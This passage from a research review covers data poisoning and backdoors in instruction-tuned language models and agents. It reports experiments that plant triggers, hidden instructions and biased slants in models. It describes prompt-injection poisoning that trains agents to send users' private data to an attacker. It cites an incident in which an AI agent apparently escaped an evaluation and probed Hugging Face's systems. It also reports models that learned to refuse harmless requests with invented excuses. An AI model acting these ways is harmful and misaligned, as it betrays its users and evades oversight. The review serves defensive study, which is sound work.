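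For now, the two explanations seem to cover different parts of the effect. Similarity predicts which prompts bring out bad behaviour, but it does not explain why training on faulty code would lead a model to praise dictators. A representation of bad speakers explains that better, but not why the behaviour varies so much across prompts and formats. The simplest version of the persona explanation, in which one evil character is behind every case, looks wrong.

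### Predicting how far bad advice spreads

Even without a settled cause, researchers can partly predict the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. If p is the share of unsafe answers, the results lay close to the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

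The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If α is −0.8 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of questions on the trained subject will give them to 21 percent of questions on the other subject. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of questions on the trained subject will give them to 50 percent on the other.

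For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so the bad behaviour spread less only when the model also learned less of it. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope β, so less of what the model learned spread to the other subject. In the example, a β of 0.4 would lower the 50 percent to about 34. This did not help with flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

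Predictions were less reliable for a model left out of the calculation, explaining a median of 67 percent of the variation in unsafe answers. The study also tested a mild form of the effect, since unsafe advice on home repairs resembles unsafe medical advice much more than a wish to enslave humanity does.

### Harmless facts that change the persona

In all these experiments, a careful reader could have spotted the bad examples. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment where that would be much harder. A team that included some of the insecure-code researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects too, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

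The same researchers wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life, all matching Hitler's biography. One answer, for example, gave Wagner as the person's favourite composer. Each answer was harmless on its own and fitted many other people. A model trained on the full set took on the persona of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

A calculation shows how harmless facts can add up. Suppose that training works roughly like weighing evidence about who is speaking. Each fact then multiplies the odds that the speaker is Hitler:

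$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_{i=1}^{90} \frac{p(\text{fact}_i \mid \text{Hitler})}{p(\text{fact}_i \mid \text{someone else})}$$

If each fact is 1.2 times as likely to be true of Hitler as of someone else, and the facts are independent, 90 of them multiply the odds that the person described is Hitler by about 13 million. A reviewer who judges one example at a time sees only the factor of 1.2.

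Unlike an ordinary backdoor, an inductive backdoor has a trigger and a planted behaviour that do not appear in the training data. The model infers both from what it already knows. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which came out that year. The training data showed only good conduct, so a search for harmful examples would have found nothing to remove.

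### Traits in data that never shows them

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data has no visible connection to that trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke the required number format and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" 12 percent of the time, and the student did so more than 60 percent of the time. Training on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no comparable effect.

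Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, while students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time. The test questions may have raised the rate because they asked for short lists of words, which resembled the number task.

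A more realistic version used worked solutions to school math problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of bad intent, discarding 56 percent of the misaligned teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, including some that recommended murder.

The effect generally requires a teacher and student that started from the same weights. Students did not reliably pick up preferences from teachers built on a different model, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls, since other models should have been able to learn from it too. Showing a model the same data in its prompt, without training, also had no effect.

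Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. The main idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. With learning rate η, the student's first step is $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and so

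$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, so the result would not follow. The theorem covers only one small step and does not establish how strong the effect will be. In the open models, preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, and nobody has identified why.

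Developers often train new models on the output of earlier versions, and the two may share starting weights. If the earlier model was misaligned, removing bad answers from its output is not enough, so developers also need to know which model wrote the data.

### Inoculation prompting

A simple remedy is to tell the model to show the unwanted trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added such an instruction to the training examples as a system prompt, then left it out when they used the model. In one experiment, every training response was in Spanish and capital letters. When the examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model, used without that prompt, answered in English but often still in capitals.

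The loss may explain why the prompt limits changes to the model's default behavior. Suppose a model would give a Spanish reply with a probability of 0.001 by default and 0.9 after a prompt describing this trait. The loss on that reply is 6.9 without the prompt and about 0.1 with it. With the prompt, the model has little left to learn from the reply, so training barely changes its default. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt has to describe the trait. A similar prompt that did not mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment from the insecure-code data.

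Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. This is useful when the developer wants that behaviour, but a model inoculated this way while training on insecure code still writes insecure code.

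Inoculation also worked against a backdoor. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 secure programs with 6,000 insecure ones whose requests contained a trigger. They added a prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the request contains "an unusual token". This largely disabled the trigger, although the prompt did not name it. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. A defender therefore has to suspect a backdoor, but does not need to know which examples are poisoned.

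The main weakness of inoculation is that the trait can come back. Tan and colleagues found that even the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this with three datasets. Inoculated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt or used a harmless prompt of similar form, sometimes even one with the opposite meaning. Models trained on a mix of bad and good examples showed similar hidden misalignment.

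The same problem affects the teaching version of the insecure code, which Tan and colleagues regard as a kind of inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found significant misalignment when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The original experiment did not detect this because its questions did not mention such a purpose.

Inoculation left less misalignment when the model trained on its own responses or when the examples included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, and these two conditions are closer to that setting. Neither condition removed the misalignment completely, so a developer who uses inoculation should also test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

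## Where instruction data comes from and who can alter it

An instruction dataset usually combines material from many sources, such as collected chats and examples of tool use. Developers who train on it rely on people and models they know little about, and a company that deploys the resulting model usually knows even less about them.

### People who write examples

Anyone who uses a chatbot can influence its next version if the developer trains on conversations. A hostile user's influence depends on who writes the responses. For InstructGPT's instruction tuning, OpenAI's contractors wrote the answers and most of the prompts, and customers supplied about a tenth of the prompts. Models seem to learn mostly from responses, so a user who can supply only prompts probably has little influence. A user has much more influence if the developer trains on whole conversations or accepts prompts paired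 with responses. The developer is responsible for checking the conversations, which a deployer normally cannot see.

A hostile contributor can also make the trained model leak other contributors' instructions. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker added 50 poisoned examples to a dataset collected from many people, and could afterwards only read the trained model's output. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then repeated other people's instructions almost word for word 3.71 times as often as it did when trained without the poisoned examples. For a smaller Llama model trained on different data, the factor was 3.08. The filters the researchers tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

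Volunteers wrote many of the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, the public collection from 2022, and other contributors reviewed them. A reviewer could use a task's written definition to spot plainly wrong answers, but the collection has about 3,000 examples per task, which is a lot for a volunteer to read. A deployer can at least inspect the whole collection, which OpenAI's customers could not do with InstructGPT's data.

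Commercial developers often pay for examples instead. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) points out that developers buy these examples from vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers. An attacker could pay a few of these workers to slip in poisoned examples. The developer may know which vendor supplied the examples but not who wrote them, and whoever deploys the model may know neither.

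One dishonest contractor could write many examples. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared its 13,000 or so instruction tuning prompts equally, each would have answered about 325. In one of the experiments below, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. It is much less clear whether an attacker could get hired and then get past a developer's checks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that adversaries could infiltrate external contractors, but that the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of altering web pages used in pretraining.

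### Repositories, teacher models and recorded sessions

Many smaller developers skip these steps and download a finished dataset from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and data. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, assumes that the developer does this without checking the data. In a typical test, the attacker adds ten poisoned pairs, which make up about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens.

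A deployer can read a public dataset and its description, but the uploader wrote both. The account name is also weak evidence of origin. According to Hive Security, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could publish a tampered model under a name people already trust.

When a teacher model writes the responses, as for Alpaca, people usually check very few of them. For the Self-Instruct dataset, one researcher checked a sample of 200. An attacker may not even need access to the student's training data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias* studies an attacker who adds poisoned examples only to the teacher's instruction data. The teacher then writes biased responses, and the student learns from them. In subliminal learning, a trait can pass to the student even when nothing in the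 responses reveals it. A deployer would therefore need to know both which teacher wrote the data and how that teacher was trained.

Models that work as agents, using tools or web pages to complete a task, often learn from recordings of other agents. One dataset of such recordings, NNetNav-WA, has about 45,000 examples, each pairing what an agent saw on a website with what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. Hundreds of agents with different personalities explore websites without a set task. Every four steps, another model infers a goal that would explain what the agent has done. A further model scores whether the whole session makes sense for its goal, and the program keeps only high-scoring sessions.

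Llama 3.1 70B does all three jobs in their description, so the review is entirely automatic. It checks whether the actions fit the goal, not whether they are safe. If the agents explore the open web, the owner of any page they visit can influence what goes into the dataset. A deployer who reads the recordings sees what the agent saw, but may not know who controlled the pages.

### Three kinds of attacker

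*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can access: the training data, the model's weights, a LoRA file that others will download, or a company's fine-tuning service. Most research assumes an attacker who can only add training data. *Malice in Agentland* compares this attacker with two others. One alters the web pages or tools that a teacher agent uses while its actions are recorded as training data, and the other publishes a tampered model for others to build on.

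Boisvert and colleagues tested all three attacks on two kinds of agent. The tool-using agents handled customer requests for an online shop in the τ-Bench benchmark, and the web agents carried out tasks on websites in the WebArena benchmark. The attacks were meant to make an agent send the user's private details or instructions to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared in a tool's output or on a web page. An attack counted as successful on a task if the agent sent the data to the attacker's address.

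| Attacker's access | Agent | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds examples | Tool-using | 2.5% (100 examples) | 97.1% |
| Adds examples | Web | 1% (454 examples) | 99.1% |
| Alters a tool | Tool-using | 5% (200 examples) | 100% |
| Alters web pages | Web | 2.3% (1,242 examples) | 91.7% |
| Publishes a tampered model | Tool-using | 50%, then clean training | Above 90% |
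| Publishes a tampered model | Web | 25%, then clean training | 100% |

An attacker who adds examples needs to know what the agent's input looks like and which actions it can take, but this information is often public. For the tool-using agent, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave the attack a success rate of about 1 percent, and 100 raised it to 97.1 percent. In the web agent, the behaviour appeared only with at least 225 poisoned examples. Larger models were no safer. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 47 percent of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on more than 99 percent with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

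The attacker who alters pages or tools hides an instruction in a web page or in the text that a tool returns, a technique called prompt injection, and doesn't need to edit the dataset. If the teacher agent obeys, the recording shows an agent reading the instruction and sending the data, and a student trained on that recording learns to do the same. The web recordings also had to pass the two models that label and score sessions, and 1,242 poisoned examples did.

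The hidden instruction was also the trigger in the tests, so some agents might have followed it without any poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues found that the attack worked on 17 percent of tool-using tasks and 41 percent of web tasks before fine-tuning, and on 100 percent and 91.7 percent after it. A student model trained on clean recordings would have been a better comparison, since any fine-tuning can change how readily a model follows instructions. Still, the increase is large, and the training turns an attack that sometimes works on one agent into lasting behavior in every copy of another.

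Someone who publishes a tampered model controls its training, so they can use as many poisoned examples as they like. Boisvert and colleagues trained models on very high shares of poisoned examples, then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. They used up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use, for the tool-using agents, and a clean copy of the dataset they had poisoned for the web agents. The planted behaviour survived in both cases.

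A developer who checked only task performance would have seen the agents improve after training on recordings from the altered environments. The tool-using agent's completion rate rose from 22.6 to 43.8 percent, and the web agent's rose from 0.6 to 16.3 percent. Most of the recordings were clean, and the full set taught the agents useful skills along with the planted behaviour.

Filtering the data did not help much either. The researchers checked the poisoned recordings with four models built to detect unsafe content. The best result was on the web pages with hidden instructions, where one model caught 69.3 percent of the poisoned examples. That left about 370, more than the 225 at which the behaviour had first appeared in the web agent.

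These tests used simulated shops and websites, and the agents had a tool for sending data to any address. A company could stop this theft by blocking unknown addresses, but Boisvert and colleagues say an attacker could plant a different action instead, such as deleting records or emailing secrets through an approved account.

### The record of real incidents

On 10 July 2026, the security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there was "no public evidence that widely used open-source models have been deliberately poisoned". By this account, poisoned instruction data in such models was still a possibility rather than a known event. Semgrep sells security tools and the article argues that the danger is serious, so it had good reason to mention any confirmed case it knew of. The statement does not cover obscure models or the private models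 of large companies.

The closest thing to a real case is an unconfirmed story on a personal blog. In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), the blogger claims to have uploaded a dataset in October 2025 with 1,000 ordinary pieces of code and 50 containing a backdoor, under a description copied from a popular dataset. The blogger reports 2,400 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in April 2026. The story is hard to check because the dataset is gone and the post's picture of its page is an AI-generated mock-up. The blogger also does not know whether anyone trained a model on the data.

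Demonstrations are much better documented. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a security flaw in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. She posted about the work on X, and Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) gives more detail. She first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests on unfamiliar subjects, and she found larger models easier to change than small ones. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may simply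 have written unsafe code regularly.

Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin. While working on drug development, the model used an email tool to send data to an outsider without telling the user. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher working alone tampered with several open-weight models. Each took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. The models added potentially malicious code whenever they had to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

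These demonstrations show that a small team can tamper with a model cheaply, but not that the tampered model would attract users or pass a careful company's tests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who want to spoil the data that models learn from. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and tampered models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

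Criminals already use public repositories, but the confirmed attacks rely on ordinary malicious code rather than anything a model has learned. Some model files use the pickle format, which can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a 2024 report of malicious pickle files on public sites.

An attacker also used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, though the dataset had nothing to do with instruction tuning. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company said the dataset had exploited two ways of running code in its data-processing system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an evaluation. The agent gained limited permission to change source code and tried to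 start the system that builds and tests software, but Hugging Face's defences blocked the attempt, and no public model, dataset or program changed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that such attacks are often more reliable than learned backdoors, because the harmful part is ordinary code. This may be why no cases of poisoned instruction data have been confirmed, or victims may not notice, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the public record, so we can infer little from it about how often poisoning happens. Attackers could also shift towards learned backdoors. Safer file formats and scanners now stop many files from running code when opened, but as *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out, they do not examine how a model behaves once it is running.

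## How poisoned examples plant a behaviour

Training raises the probability of a poisoned response in the same way as a clean one. If a phrase, instruction or kind of task nearly always comes with the same sort of response, the model can lower its loss by linking the two. It then tends to apply the link to new inputs.

### Linking a phrase to an answer

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, explain this with a much simpler model, a classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase in a text to decide whether the text is positive. Let w be the weight of the trigger phrase and s the sum of the other weights. The probability of "positive" is p = σ(w + s), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One training step on an example labelled "positive" then changes w by

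$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)$$

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a hostile film review contains the trigger phrase, and the classifier gives it a 2 percent chance of being positive. If the label falsely calls it positive, the phrase's weight rises by 0.98η. A favourable review that the classifier already rates at 90 percent raises the weight by only 0.1η. False labels therefore teach the link faster, but correct ones teach it too.

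The other words in the hostile review gain as much weight as the trigger phrase. But a word like "boring" also appears in many clean examples with a negative label, and these push its weight back down. The trigger phrase appears in few or no clean examples, so it keeps most of the weight it gained.

Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, which are far more complicated. They tuned Google's T5 models, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each. Half the datasets were about sentiment and half about abusive comments. Five of the ten contained poisoned examples that linked the phrase "James Bond" to a favourable label. They tested the models on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data, such as judging product reviews and detecting threats. Every test input was negative or abusive, and the researchers inserted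 "James Bond" into each one.

With 100 falsely labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8 percent of these inputs as positive or harmless. With correctly labelled examples, it misclassified 55.6 percent after 100 examples and 77.6 percent after 400. Some of these mistakes may be ordinary errors, but those cannot account for much of the effect, because the poisoned models were as accurate as ever on inputs without the phrase. Li and colleagues exclude ordinary errors in their own tests by counting only inputs that the model otherwise classifies correctly.

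The trigger phrase's ordinary meaning did little to prevent the attack. "This talentless actor" also worked as a trigger for favourable labels, although it is an insult. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the 3-billion-parameter model's error rate was more than double that of the smallest. The models learned the link between trigger and label more slowly than they learned the tasks, mostly between the third and sixth pass through the data. Wan and colleagues tried stopping training early as one defence.

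### Why the link spreads to other tasks

An instruct model uses the same weights for every task, so if training gives a phrase a favourable meaning in film reviews, the phrase can keep that meaning when the model classifies comments as threats or non-threats. This is the same kind of generalisation that let FLAN perform tasks it was not trained on.

Wan and colleagues' second experiment tested how far the link between a trigger phrase and a behaviour spreads to new kinds of task. They trained models on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested them on 119 tasks from other categories. In the poisoned examples, the response was just the trigger phrase, whatever the task. When the phrase appeared in test inputs, the poisoned models' scores fell by an average of 39.3 points, and by almost 70 points on question rewriting. A clean model lost about 8 points on the same inputs, partly because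 inserting the phrase, which is a name, can make the reference answer wrong. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2.

The number of poisoned tasks strongly affected how far scores fell. The researchers kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and spread them across 2 to 72 tasks. With two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than in the clean model. With 18 tasks, the drop varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0 in every run.

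A likely explanation is that, with only two poisoned tasks, the model can lower its loss by learning either that the phrase calls for a strange answer in any task or that it does so only in those two. Clean examples of other tasks don't favour the general rule. With dozens of poisoned tasks, the general rule is much simpler than one that lists each poisoned task.

The poisoned examples showed the trigger phrase being repeated as the answer, but the models often produced a single letter or stopped at once. Their outputs averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. They had learned not to give a proper answer when the phrase appeared, but had not reliably learned to repeat it.

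In this experiment, the largest model was less vulnerable than the smallest. It lost 25.0 points, while the smallest lost 36.9. Wan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Perhaps larger models are better at extending a meaningful pattern, such as a favourable view of a name, but are harder to disrupt with answers that make no sense.

### Poisoned instructions with correct answers

An attacker can also leave the inputs and answers alone and change only the instruction. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) replaced the instructions in a small share of the training examples, as little as 1 percent, in four classification datasets. The labels stayed correct, but the new instruction appeared only with examples that had one label, such as positive film reviews. Someone who checked every answer against its input would find no mistakes, even though the answer could be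 predicted from the new instruction alone.

Models from the FLAN-T5 family, a later version of FLAN, learned to rely on the poisoned instruction. In the most effective version of the attack, it made them give the attacker's chosen label to an average of 95.4 percent of test inputs whose correct label was different. The best of five older attacks, which altered the inputs instead, averaged 46.0 percent. Accuracy with ordinary instructions stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

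Xu and colleagues suggest that instructions make strong triggers because instruction-tuned models give them more weight than the rest of the input. They did not test this, but it fits what Wu and colleagues found, that tuned models' replies depend more consistently on the instruction. The instruction did not have to make sense to work as a trigger. A sentence about applying for a PhD worked on 80.4 percent of inputs on average, though on only 27.6 percent of those in a dataset of tweets.

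The planted link also spread to 15 datasets that the researchers had not poisoned. A model that had learned to answer "Yes" when asked whether a review was positive might also answer "Yes" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. The planted behaviour can also be a string of text instead of a label. In a separate test, a Llama 2 model learned to produce chosen strings, including meaningless characters, more than 92 percent of the time.

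These results suggest that a user who supplies only prompts may have more influence than the evidence on responses implies. Even if a contractor adds the correct answer to each prompt, the link between an instruction and an answer can still form. Wan and colleagues likewise note that their correctly labelled examples would work even if the developer supplied the labels. The risk is probably greatest for tasks with short, predictable answers, because in open-ended requests the contractor decides most of what the response says.

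### How exact the link is

A model can learn a broader trigger than the one in its training data. Xu and colleagues found that a tenth of a poisoned instruction could be enough to set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. The backdoor worked about equally well wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt, and other trigger words could also set it off.

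The best evidence on what happens inside a model comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Certain trigger words make the models switch from English to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads these triggers activate overlap substantially with those that normally represent the output language. The trigger seems to be a new way to activate components the model already has.

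The models form a representation of the trigger in roughly the first quarter of their layers. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), removing certain internal features linked to the trigger suppressed the language switch. Activating such features in prompts without a trigger made the model change language, mainly to French.

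This fits the evidence that instruction tuning largely reuses existing attention heads. It may also help explain why so few examples are enough, since the model only has to learn when to do something, not how to do it. But switching languages is an unusually clean behaviour, and nobody has shown that backdoors planted by instruction tuning work the same way.

### Responses that look normal

Wrong labels and one-letter answers would soon annoy users. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied poisoned responses that are fluent and mostly answer the question. Every response in one set mentioned McDonald's, while every response in the other declined a harmless request and gave a plausible reason. Neither set had a trigger, so the behaviour could appear with any request.

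The researchers trained Meta's OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, 1 to 10 percent of which came from one of these sets. They tested the models on instructions from Dolly, which differ considerably from the training data. The models mentioned the brand more often as the poisoned share grew, and larger models mentioned it more than smaller ones. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first. A model trained on the refusals would not name the largest American state, giving a lack of "access to real-time information" as the reason. Neither the question nor the excuse came from the training data, so the model had learned to invent reasons for refusing.

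The text stayed fluent, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. On MMLU, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39 percent without poisoning and 25.36 percent after training on either poisoned set at the highest poisoning level. But both scores are barely better than guessing, so there was little room for them to fall. The result is therefore little evidence about whether such poisoning harms a capable model.

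Newer models were not always easier to poison. When at most 5 percent of the data was poisoned, Llama 2 7B mentioned the brand less often than the original Llama or OPT models of similar size.

### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted behaviour that appears only on a chosen subject. The model should respond as if the user had added an instruction that nobody wrote. If p is this hidden instruction and X is the set of requests about the subject, the attacker wants

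$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \in X \\ \text{the response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training examples pair ordinary requests about the subject with responses written as if p were there. The model never sees p, but behaving as if it had makes all of these responses more likely at once, so training moves it in that direction.

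The researchers added such examples to Alpaca's 52,000 and asked the resulting model 200 new questions about each subject. They used ChatGPT to judge whether the answers were negative. With 52 poisoned examples about Joe Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0 to 40 percent. The table gives the results with 520 poisoned examples. Its third and fifth columns give the results when the researchers openly told a model to be subtly negative.

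| Subject | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told to be negative | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher, told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model was more negative than a clean model given the instruction explicitly. Training on poisoned responses written by the teacher model, text-davinci-003, brought it close to the teacher's own level of negativity.

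Two comparisons show that the model had linked the slant to the subject. Adding the same requests about Biden with neutral responses left the negative share at 0.5 percent, so the slant did not come simply from training on more examples about him. When the researchers instead attached slanted responses to random requests, as Shu and colleagues had done, the share reached only 10.5 percent. The slant also had little effect on answers about related subjects.

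Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest subject to influence because pretraining contains so much debate about it, while OpenAI was fairly new. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, an invented brand was likewise easier to plant than a real one. *PoisonForge*, the poisoning benchmark, found the opposite, with common words easier to plant than rare ones. The three studies planted different things, and none of them varied familiarity alone, so it is still unclear how familiarity affects poisoning.

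In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to insert a harmless line into any Python program. The line appeared in 39.6 percent of answers to Python problems but only 3.0 percent of answers to Java ones. The 13-billion-parameter model was less affected than the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that because the line is unrelated to the request, it acts like noise in the data, which may affect larger models less. That could also explain why Wan and colleagues' largest model was less prone to the meaningless answers.

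### When the task itself is the condition

*PoisonForge* ties the planted behaviour to a kind of task instead of a trigger or a subject. In the main experiments, the task was to write a poem from a title, and the attacker wanted a particular year, animal, place or person to appear in the poem. The training data had ten poisoned examples and 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks.

The researchers tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each with 16 versions of the poisoned data. When trained on the version of the data that affected it most, every model except Mistral 7B mentioned the planted item in more than 70 percent of poems, and Qwen3 8B had the highest rate, at 91.5 percent. The average over all models and versions was only 38.8 percent. An attacker who could not test the versions beforehand should expect a rate closer to this average. Success varied with the planted item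 and how often the poisoned responses mentioned it, but had no clear relation to model size.

Some versions planted a category instead of a single word. In one, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the tuned models used 39 different years on average, 82 percent of which had not appeared in the poisoned examples. The models had evidently learned to mention a year rather than copy the ones they had seen. With famous people, they mostly repeated the two or three names in the data. This may be because three singers could be examples of many things, while a year belongs to an obvious series.

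The average success rate also varied by task. It was 38.8 percent for poems, 22.0 percent for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3 percent for turning a list of facts into a story. A poem's title constrains the content far less than a list of facts does.

These results come from LoRA training. With full fine-tuning, the average success rate across three models was 4.7 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for LoRA. The researchers think LoRA concentrates the effect of the poisoned examples in fewer weights. However, their full fine-tuning also used a learning rate one tenth as high, so the method may not be the only cause. Including the instruction in the loss also lowered the success rate.

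On tasks the attacker had not chosen, the planted item appeared in an average of 0.47 percent of outputs, and in at most 6.6 percent for any combination of model and version. Scores on three standard benchmarks, including MMLU, changed by an average of one percentage point after poisoning, and 16 of the 36 scores rose slightly. Most of these models scored well above chance before poisoning, unlike Shu and colleagues' model, so these results are much better evidence that poisoning can leave general ability intact.

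### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of containing no triggers. Even if one request does contain it, a single wrong answer changes the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. Standard benchmarks are no better for finding task-level poisoning, because multiple-choice exams don't include tasks such as writing poems.

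A test can trigger the planted behaviour and still miss it by grading something else. Yan and colleagues used a common set of Python problems that grades a program by whether it gives the right results. The poisoned model inserted the extra line in 39.6 percent of its answers, yet it solved 12.8 percent of the problems, compared with 9.8 percent for the clean model. An extra line that does not affect the results does not lower the score. Similarly, a poem that mentions Guatemala may be perfectly good, and a reader would have to see many such poems to notice the pattern.

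Slanted opinions are easier to catch, but only if a tester asks about the right subject. GPT-4 rated the poisoned Alpaca's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's. On general instructions, the poisoned model scored 5.0 and the clean model 5.1.

Averages can also hide behaviour that has spread. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of responses on the chosen task. Of the 108, 23 also produced it in at least 60 percent of responses on some other task. This is compatible with the low leakage in PoisonForge, which was averaged over 50 tasks. If a planted word appears in 60 percent of outputs on one of those tasks and never on the others, the average is 1.2 percent. A tester who checks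 each task separately is more likely to notice the word, even without knowing which task the attacker chose.

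## How many poisoned examples are needed

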